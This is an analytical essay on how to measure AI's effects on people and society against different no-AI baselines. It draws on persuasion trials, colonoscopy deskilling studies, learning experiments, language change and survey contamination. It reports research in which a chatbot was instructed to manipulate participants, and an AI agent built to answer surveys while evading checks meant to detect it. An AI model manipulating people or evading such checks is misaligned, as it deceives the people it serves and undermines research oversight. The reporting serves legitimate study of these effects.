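Their nine studies included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read short arguments for one side on digital flip cards. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that argued for one side. The researchers gave the model the same kind of hidden goal in both AI groups, but told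 it to use manipulative techniques in one and not to deceive anyone in the other. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

| Subject | How researchers presented the cards | Results of the AI groups compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Opinions summarised from top search results | Both AI groups more often strengthened their view, changed sides or agreed to sign a petition. |
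| Finance | Analysts' arguments for and against the funds | Both AI groups more often strengthened their view, changed sides or invested their bonus. |
| Health | Reviews from focus groups | People changed sides more often with the AI told to manipulate. With the other AI, they strengthened their view less often than card readers did. |

Akbulut and colleagues accurately call the cards a "non-AI baseline", but the cards are another way of persuading people. A result of "no difference" would mean that the AI persuaded people about as well as the cards did, and both might have been very persuasive. The reported odds ratios therefore depend heavily on how persuasive the cards are. Suppose 30% of people change sides after talking to the AI. If 10% change sides after reading the cards, the odds ratio is (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (10 ÷ 90), or about 3.9. If the cards are better written and 30% change sides after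 reading them, the odds ratio falls to 1, even though the AI is as persuasive as before.

Something like this may have happened in the health studies. The cards were unusually effective, perhaps because participants trusted reviews from focus groups more than they trusted analysts or search results. Akbulut and colleagues mention this as a partial explanation for the AI's weaker results on health. They also suggest that the model's safety training made it less engaging on that subject, and participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful. A third group that read nothing would help separate these explanations.

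For some purposes, though, the cards are the better comparison. If Ana's city wants to know whether to worry more about campaign chatbots than about leaflets, it should compare the two. Researchers can also choose another form of influence as a standard. DeliberationBench, for example, compares chatbots with deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens study and discuss an issue.

Researchers can also compare the two AI groups with each other, which requires no AI-free condition. This is close to one of the European Commission's readings of "otherwise", which is what people would have decided if nobody had used the manipulative technique on them. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when researchers told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they did not, but the two groups' opinions and actions did not differ significantly. In finance,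 the model strengthened more people's views when it was told to manipulate than when it was not.

### What one conversation does to people as they are now

A short trial can still measure how one conversation, compared with a specified alternative, affects people as they are now. Suppose researchers invite a thousand residents of Ana's city, most of whom use AI every day. Half discuss the congestion charge with an assistant for ten minutes, while the other half read a leaflet. If the first group ends up 6 points more favourable, that difference is the effect of the conversation relative to the leaflet, apart from chance error. The participants' years of AI use do not bias the comparison, because both groups share that history.

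Those years do affect the size of the measured effect. Suppose the assistant's arguments raise support by 10 points among people who have never heard them and have no effect on anyone else. A trial held before the arguments have spread finds an effect of 10 points. Two years later, 80% of residents have already heard them from their own assistants or from friends who use one, and the same trial finds an effect of 2 points. Someone reading only the second result might conclude that AI hardly influences opinion on the charge, but the effect is small partly because AI has already influenced so many residents.

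## What people can do and think after AI is taken away

Participants in a short trial have already used AI for years. Researchers can look for the effects of that use by switching the AI off and testing the people who were using it. This gives the AI-withdrawn baseline, the easiest of the four to measure because it requires neither old records nor people who have never used AI. The best-known attempt to measure it comes from medicine.

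### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) collected these rates from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

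The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall is 6.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. (The figure of 22.1% in an earlier review, Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, predates the published article.)

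The study was not randomised. Every "before" examination took place in autumn 2021 and every "after" examination that winter, so anything else that changed in between could have contributed to the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

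Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, so part of the drop could reflect an unusually good autumn followed by an ordinary winter. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes this kind of evidence as a "signal", meaning it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it.

### How the same AI can look helpful and harmful

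On days with AI during those later months, doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That is between the two rates without AI, so whether AI appears to raise or lower detection depends on which of those rates is the baseline.

| Baseline | Detection without AI | Detection with AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-withdrawn (same months, AI off) | 22.4% | 25.3% | +2.9 points |
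| Earlier-self (before AI arrived) | 28.4% | 25.3% | −3.1 points |

A hospital manager deciding whether to switch the software off tomorrow would look at the first row and keep it. Someone asking whether the hospital should have bought it would look at the second and have doubts. The two results are related by simple arithmetic:

effect against earlier self = effect against AI-withdrawn + change in unaided performance,

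or −3.1 = 2.9 − 6.0. The sign reverses whenever people's unaided performance falls by more than the AI adds back.

These numbers don't prove that the reversal happened. The patients differed between periods, and both effects are small compared with chance error. A rough calculation from the published counts gives intervals of −1.5 to +7.5 points for the gain and −7.5 to +1.4 for the loss. Budzyń and colleagues' adjusted comparison also found no statistically significant difference between AI-assisted examinations and those done before AI was introduced.

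If unaided detection did fall, however, the randomised trials in this field may overstate how much AI improves on doctors' original performance. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average, and they suggest that exposure to AI may have lowered detection in the control arms. If doctors in those trials had lost six points of unaided detection, as the Polish doctors seemed to, their detection with AI would be only about two points higher than it was before they were exposed to AI. Randomly assigning patients does not prevent this if the same doctors treat both groups.

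### Doctors who did not get worse

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through three phases: before AI, with it and after its removal. The researchers planned the trial before collecting the data, but every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

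| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was taken away were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate, adjusted for patients' age and sex, was 0.69, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss of that size. But the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian figures would not show a decline confined to polyps under 5 millimetres.

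Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians' final-phase examinations came, on average, about four months after their examinations with AI. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since AI had not improved their detection.

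A Japanese study makes the first explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors kept using AI while the researchers measured their work without it, but their unaided detection did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. However, doctors could have improved through practice over the three years, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

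The same problem affects the inexperienced Norwegians. Their final examinations took place well over a year after their first ones on average, and trainees normally improve in that time. If they would have reached 40% without AI, then finishing at 36.3% is a loss, even though it is above where they started. The earlier-self baseline cannot detect this kind of loss, because it assumes that a person would have stood still. (Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are imprecise.)

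### Learning with AI and taking the test alone

Experiments on learning avoid that assumption by randomly assigning some people to learn without AI, so both groups have the same time to improve. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these experiments, including one by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group on mathematics practice, but 17% lower on an exam without it. A GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss.

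Other experiments in the review had mixed results:

| Participants | What they did with AI | Results without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 52 software developers | Learned a new programming library | They averaged about 50% on a quiz, against 67% for those who had learned without AI. |
| 117 university students | Wrote essays, which scored higher | Knowledge gains did not differ significantly from those of other groups. |
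| 133 patent lawyers | Drafted documents during a three-month study | Senior lawyers accounted for most of the advantage, and juniors gained nothing on average. |
| Undergraduates | Studied with ordinary generative AI | They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher and kept a gain a week later. |

AI can evidently leave people better or worse at working alone, depending on how they use it. A week later, the undergraduates who had asked AI to explain concepts showed a larger gain than those who had it write for them.

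*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on what happens in the first minutes after AI is taken away. In the first experiment, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access without warning for three more. That group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group.

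That gap was probably inflated because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could pass this test by copying answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%). In the third, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

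People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so the results may largely reflect a change in effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. In two of the three experiments, people who had lost the AI also skipped significantly more problems. They had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues say it is unknown whether the impairment lasts for hours or days.

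The Argentine experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* offered rewards for good performance and found no such harm. Its 1,174 participants solved a business problem with or without AI and then answered questions without it. Those who had used AI did no worse on the questions, and the less educated among them did 0.17 standard deviations better than their control group, though this was far less than their gain of 1.24 during the task. The questions concerned the problem they had just worked on, so participants could reuse what the AI had told them, whereas Liu's participants faced new problems.

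Evidence over longer periods is weaker because it is not randomised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. By contrast, customer-support staff in a study that Riva and colleagues review kept part of their productivity gain when their AI assistant went down. The assistant, trained on text from the best performers, had raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15%.

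### Beliefs that outlast the conversation

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Talking to a chatbot about the items improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But their accuracy on new items they judged alone straight after these conversations was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

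Their accuracy at the beginning of each session, before any help, did not change significantly. A lasting loss of skill should have lowered those scores too, so the decline may be another passing effect of having just relied on AI. But each test contained only about four new items per person, so Rani and colleagues could have missed a real change.

Changes in particular beliefs seem to last better. Costello and colleagues used a chatbot to argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Rani and colleagues, who modelled their own chatbot on it, report that these conversations reduced belief by 22% and that the reduction lasted. The effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, so people probably kept the change because they had learned facts they could remember without the chatbot.

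Durable persuasion is hard to detect by taking AI away. Suppose AI shifts a belief by I points and a share r of the shift survives its removal. Comparing the person with and without AI then gives

measured effect = (1 − r) × I.

If AI alone raised Ana's support for the congestion charge from 40 to 70, and 25 of those 30 points remain after she loses her assistant, the measured effect is 5 points. If all 30 remain, the measured effect is zero, the same as for an assistant that never influenced her. With skills, the comparison can instead exaggerate AI's benefit, as it may have done in Poland.

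### How long a break would have to be

On her first day without the assistant, Ana keeps trying to use it. She has not yet found her calculator or remembered which section of the city's website has the traffic figures. Her performance that day reflects both the disruption to her habits, which may soon pass, and any lasting loss of skill.

In a crossover drug trial, each patient takes two treatments in turn, separated by a washout period so that the first drug can leave the body. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials of AI in colonoscopy. Those would need a washout period too, but nobody knows how long habits take to recover, and the answer probably differs between reading a scan and weighing a political argument.

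Ana scores 11 out of 20 on the quiz about the charge without AI, and would have scored 13 two years ago. If she reached 12 after a month without the assistant and 13 after six months, a test on the first day would show a loss of two points, and a test after six months would show none. A city considering a permanent ban on AI would care more about the second result.

After a longer break, however, the test measures the effects of the break as well as those of AI. During those six months Ana reads the newspaper, forgets some of what the assistant taught her and practises arithmetic because she has to. She may also refuse to go without AI for that long, as some of METR's developers refused to work without it.

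A score of 13 also doesn't mean that she has become her earlier self again. She may now get a question about bus speeds right because the assistant once explained it, and miss one about the city budget that she would have answered correctly two years ago. She still remembers the arguments that persuaded her, and any choices she made because of them have already had effects. Even a break that erased all of this would only return her to the person she was before she used AI. If Ana had never used it, she would have spent those two years learning from other sources, and a break can't give her that knowledge.

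The younger Ana grew up with an AI tutor, so she has no earlier self from before AI to return to. An article that Riva and colleagues cite distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire it during training. If the younger Ana never learned to check a budget by hand, taking her AI away will not give her that ability. She could learn it at 28, but as an adult whose schooling, reading and friendships had all involved AI.

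## Why a person without AI is not a society without AI

Switching off Ana's assistant doesn't stop the rest of her city from using AI. Her neighbour Jorge has never opened an AI assistant, but he reads a local newspaper whose reporter drafts articles with a chatbot, and he argues about the congestion charge with Ana, who repeats what her assistant told her. On polling day he will vote on a proposal that officials wrote with AI's help. If his opinion depends on whether other people use AI, there is interference. We can then learn from Jorge what a non-user thinks in a city where many people use AI, which may differ from what he would think in a city without it.

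### How an experiment can find 3 points when the full effect is 12

Suppose that a resident's support for the charge, from 0 to 100, is

support = 40 + 3 × (1 if the resident uses AI, 0 if not) + 10 × (share of residents who use AI).

The numbers are invented and describe typical residents, not Ana herself. The 3 points come from a resident's own use of AI. The last term is the social effect, which reaches everyone through conversation, newspapers and campaigns.

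| Share using AI | Non-users | Users | City average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | none | 40 |
| 50% | 45 | 48 | 46.5 |
| 90% | 49 | 52 | 51.7 |

At 90% use, researchers toss a coin to decide which of a thousand residents go without AI during the campaign. Everybody complies, and a thousand people are too few to change the city. The group with AI averages 52 and the group without it 49, so the experiment correctly finds that a resident's own use has an effect of 3 points. But in a society without AI, the same users would have scored 40, 12 points lower. Jorge would also have scored 40, so AI has raised his score by 9 points although he never used it. Recruiting a million participants from a much larger city would make the 3-point estimate more precise, but the experiment still wouldn't measure the 12-point difference between a society with AI and one without it.

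The researchers would like to work out the other 9 points from surveys, but they do not know the 40 or the 10. They know that non-users score 49 when 90% of residents use AI, so

support without AI + 0.9 × social effect = 49.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation. Here are three.

| Support without AI | Social effect | Non-users at 90% use | Users at 90% use | Full effect of AI on a user |
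|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +10 | 49 | 52 | +12 |
| 49 | 0 | 49 | 52 | +3 |
| 58 | −10 | 49 | 52 | −6 |

The experiment would still find +3 in the last row, where AI makes its own users more supportive of the charge but turns the city as a whole against it, perhaps because AI-written campaign messages have made everyone suspicious.

Only a change in the share of users can separate these cases. If that share rises from 90% to 92%, non-users' support changes by +0.2, 0 or −0.2 points, depending on the case. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 and each survey reaches 1,000 non-users. The change between two surveys then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and dividing by the 0.02 change in share gives a standard error of 56 points for the social effect. If the surveys had spanned the rise from 10% to 90%, the standard error would have been 1.4 points. Positivity fails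 here for whole societies because no comparable city with little or no AI remains.

The straight line is an assumption. If Jorge hears the main arguments from the first friend who uses an assistant, later friends add little. The social effect would then look close to zero near 90% use, even if it had changed his views a lot earlier.

### AI's vocabulary in human conversation

Nobody has measured a social effect like this for opinions about a road toll. Vocabulary is easier to trace, because early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" far more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched for such words in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation, where speakers can't paste in text. They compared each word's use with that of a mixture of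 other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects, and use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

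"Delve" later fell 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI, and newer models also use it less. AI has influenced speakers who avoid "delve" because of that association as well as those who picked it up from a chatbot, so a return to the old frequency would not mean that AI's influence had ended.

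The comparison words represent English without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may have changed how often people say those too. Yakura and colleagues chose words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and left out close synonyms, but they concede that they cannot rule out an effect on the comparison words. Their estimate therefore measures how much the words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do have risen relative to other words, in a language that ChatGPT may have changed more broadly.

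A smaller study found a similar but less consistent pattern. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty AI-associated words became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms showed no significant change. But individually, only five of the twenty rose significantly, and two, "crucial" and "realm", fell significantly.

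These speakers could have learned the words from a chatbot, an AI-written article or one another. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested whether people carry an AI's wording into conversations with others. In the first experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which had instructions to be warm with half of them and formal with the rest, so one group saw "sorry" more often and the other saw "regarding" more often. Each participant then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who had taken no part in the chat. An average utterance contained 3.00 words that the participant's own AI had used, compared with 2.79 words from the AI of somebody in the other group, a small but statistically significant difference. In a second experiment, 20 teams solved a puzzle with a voice assistant, and their use of its names for the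 main elements rose by about 6 percentage points after the assistant mentioned them.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026), a study of real ChatGPT transcripts, found that people adapt their style to the chatbot about as much as they adapt to another person. But the chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people, which no person does. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one source with many connections always used the same variant of a word, and the variant spread to members who had no contact with that source. Jorge could pick up "meticulous" in this way. It is unknown whether he would pick up a view about congestion charges as easily, since people give much less thought to their choice of words than to a vote.

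### AI text that non-users read

Several research groups have run AI detectors over large collections of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applied a single detector to 490,000 English-language pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examined written statements in the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish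 parliament.

| Text | Date | Share with signs of AI writing or editing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English web pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
| New English-language websites | mid-2025 | about 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
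| US newspaper articles | summer 2025 | about 9% | *AI use in American newspapers* |
| UK statements with at least one flagged paragraph | early 2026 | 15.5%, up from 2.4% in 2021 | Suvanto and colleagues |
| Swedish motions with at least one flagged paragraph | 2025–26 | 9.4%, up from 1.0% in 2021–22 | Suvanto and colleagues |

The two figures for the whole web differ by more than a factor of two, probably because the two groups counted different things. Bestvater and colleagues report pages on which their detector found significant signs of AI, without correcting for the pages it missed. Language does not explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues find more AI text on English pages than on others. In the parliamentary data, the first year's texts predate ChatGPT, so that year's rate shows how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI text.

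The average reader may also find AI text on fewer than 24% of the pages they read, because people presumably spend more time on the web's most central sites than on its least central ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central. Reading about a local referendum could be an exception, because the less connected tiers of the web contain small businesses, local associations and even a Zurich city council, which are the kinds of organisation that would publish something about a road toll. AI-written articles are also more common in small local newspapers than in larger ones.

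Jorge would seldom know when he was reading AI text. In an audit of 200 flagged newspaper articles, 96.5% of authors disclosed no AI use, and Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in any parliamentary text. Checking several sources may also help him less than before. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, though they found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread.

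Official writing in other places shows the same trend. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports signs of AI-assisted writing in four of ten government-related sources by 2026, up from almost none in 2021. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the style of press releases from the US Congress also changed quickly between 2021 and 2025, as measured by their growing use of the em dash, which chatbots favour. A congressional aide may have pasted in a chatbot's sentence or started to write like a chatbot, and *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell which from the text alone. Jorge reads the same sentence either way, but a researcher who wants to know how people now write without AI can no longer use recent text as a reliable sample.

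### Fewer people to ask

AI can also affect non-users by drawing away the people who used to help them. Programmers posted 1,442 questions in July 2026 on Stack Overflow, a site where they answer one another's questions, about 99% fewer than at its peak in 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. But the peak came eight years before ChatGPT, so Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* separates the site's long decline from the later arrival of generative AI. Using 2014 as the no-AI baseline would attribute the whole decline to AI.

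The kinds of question that disappeared are better evidence that AI contributed to the decline. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The basic questions declined mainly in topics that programmers had already discussed at length, where chatbots had the most text to learn from. A beginner who avoids AI can still search the archive of roughly 24 million questions, but it will contain less and less about new software.

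Other communities show no such loss. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as legal and personal finance advice, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies of various sites had found anything from a 25% decline to none.

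Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of communities were already diverging. In communities for casual curiosity, posts fell by 18% after the release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years.

Even this careful comparison leaves out part of what a society-wide estimate needs. Ibrahim and Zaki chose hobby communities because anything that affects all of Reddit affects both groups equally and cancels out. If AI made people post less everywhere on Reddit, that effect would cancel out too.

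### When AI answers the survey

To estimate a social effect on beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they think, and the answers may now come from AI. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that could complete surveys and evade checks meant to catch it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

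Such an agent is possible, but that does not show that many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person sends them the link, and agents that live in a survey company's panel without human involvement. They argue that nobody has shown agents of the third kind operating on a scale that matters. One of these researchers works for the recruitment platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

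The amount of AI use depends heavily on where researchers find their participants.

- A study that Prolific funded flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The lead author thinks that most of the flagged responses came from crude older bots. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test Prolific's detection tool.
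- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who had AI help with at least one written answer. They estimated under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk in a study of 250 people in mid-2025, relying on clues such as pasted text.
- In a pilot study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of them may have had innocent reasons.

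Sehgal and colleagues found that Prolific workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of their submissions, which suggests that a well-run panel is still usable. But a researcher trying to detect a small social effect can tolerate less error. Suppose that non-users really average 49 and that AI-written answers average 60. If AI writes 1% of the answers in one survey and 5% in the next, measured support rises by 0.44 points although nobody has changed their mind. That is more than twice the 0.2-point change that would have revealed the social effect in Ana's city.

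Removing the AI-written answers does not solve every case. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns about people who consult AI while working out what to say, and whose answers then look human but carry the model's slant. If Ana's cousin has no view on the charge but asks a chatbot about it during the survey and is persuaded, the pollster records a sincere opinion that the survey helped create.

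### Bans, outages and rollouts

Researchers can't randomly assign societies to have AI, but sometimes many people lose or gain it at once. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also used more tools to get around internet blocks.

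The comparison measures the short-run effect of making one chatbot hard to access. ChatGPT was four months old, so Italian schools, newspapers and employers had barely begun to adjust to it. Italians kept whatever they had already learned from it, and foreign websites continued to publish AI text.

A ban in Ana's city at 90% use would disrupt far more work, but it still wouldn't produce a city without AI. Suppose every resident stops using AI for a month and immediately loses the 3 points from personal use. The social effect fades more slowly, because residents remember the arguments and still have the leaflets. If a tenth of its 9 points fades within the month, users' level would fall from 52 to 48.1, still about 8 points above the AI-free level of 40.

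Outages are even shorter, but they affect everyone at once. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading in US shares declined while ChatGPT was down. Their estimate includes investors' reactions to one another, which a trial that took ChatGPT away from a few traders would miss. But during the hours an outage lasts, traders keep their training and habits, and companies keep their AI-written reports.

Gradual rollouts can last long enough for people to adjust. Google introduced its AI search summaries at different times in different countries, and France still had none when the Reuters Institute surveyed it in 2026. A researcher could compare French readers with Belgian ones before and after the summaries reached Belgium. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), whose work Ibrahim and Zaki describe, studied the summaries' effect on Reddit and found that comments rose by 12% in communities that Google indexes,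 with no detectable change in new posts.

These comparisons identify the effect of one AI product in places that already have other AI. French readers have chatbots and read AI-written pages from other countries. To see how much a regional comparison can miss, suppose that 4 of the 10 points in the social effect come from AI use in a resident's own region, and the other 6 come from AI use across the country, through national newspapers and the web. Suppose also that one small region has no AI users, while 90% of people elsewhere use AI.

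| | Own use | Regional effect | National effect | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with 90% use | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 51.7 |
| Region with no use | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 45.4 |
| Country with no AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The two regions differ by 6.3 points, but AI has raised support by 11.7 points in the first region. The other 5.4 points were added in both regions, so they cancel out in the comparison. Economists call this the missing-intercept problem, and it arises whenever they estimate a national effect by comparing places within a nation.

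### Twitter's chronological group

When Twitter began ranking posts with an algorithm in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of its users on a reverse-chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure how much the algorithm amplified politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

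A group of this size that lasts for years avoids several weaknesses of a ban. Twitter chose its members at random, and they had time to settle into the older kind of feed. But they still followed people who used the ranked feed. If the algorithm showed Ana a post and she shared it, her followers in the chronological group could see it too. Politicians could also learn which posts did well under the algorithm and write more of them, and the chronological group would see those as well. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot give an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's average effect, because users in this group were still exposed to its indirect effects.

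The group provides a good non-user baseline for Twitter's algorithm, equivalent to Jorge's 49. It cannot provide the equivalent of 40, because that would require a Twitter where nobody had a ranked feed. A larger group would help only if it included most of the people its members follow.

### Places that AI reached late

Historians and economists have estimated the effects of technologies that changed whole societies, so a critic could ask why AI should be different. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) found that European cities that had adopted the printing press in the late 1400s grew 60% faster over the following century than similar cities that had not. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) compared American cities that got television in different years, and attributed between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s to television. Others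 have studied radio by comparing places with good and poor reception.

The best-known case of a place that a technology reached late is a Canadian town that researchers called Notel. Its location in a valley blocked television reception until 1973. Tannis MacBeth Williams and colleagues tested residents shortly before television arrived and again two years later, and did the same in two similar towns that already had it (*The Impact of Television*, 1986). Among other changes, Notel's children became more aggressive after television arrived.

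These studies show that wide reach alone does not prevent researchers from estimating a technology's effects. They also have the same limitation as the regional comparison. Notel had no television, but its newspapers covered politicians who had adapted to television, and its shops sold products advertised on it. The researchers could estimate how television's arrival affected a town in a country that already had it, but they could not observe a Canada without television.

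Fewer places lack AI the way Notel lacked television. Television needed a transmitter within range, whereas a chatbot works on phones that people already own. Many places without AI also lack an internet connection, and they differ from Ana's city in income, schooling and much else. Differences in the amount of AI are easier to find. Visokay and colleagues report less AI text in languages other than English, and older people use chatbots less than younger people do. A researcher could compare places with more and less AI and extrapolate to zero.

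The extrapolation depends on the places being alike in other respects. Suppose 90% of people in Ana's city use AI but only 30% in a rural district, and the social effect is 10 in both, all of it local. If support without AI would be 40 in both, non-users score 49 and 43, and a straight line through those scores correctly gives 40 at zero use. Now suppose support without AI would be only 35 in the district, because people there depend more on their cars. Its non-users then score 38, and the line gives 32.5 for Ana's city, which makes AI's full effect on a user look like 19.5 points instead of 12. If nobody surveys the district until 80% of its people use AI, its non-users score 43 and the line gives −5, which is below the scale's minimum of 0.

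## Rebuilding the missing baseline from old records, simulations and AI-free groups

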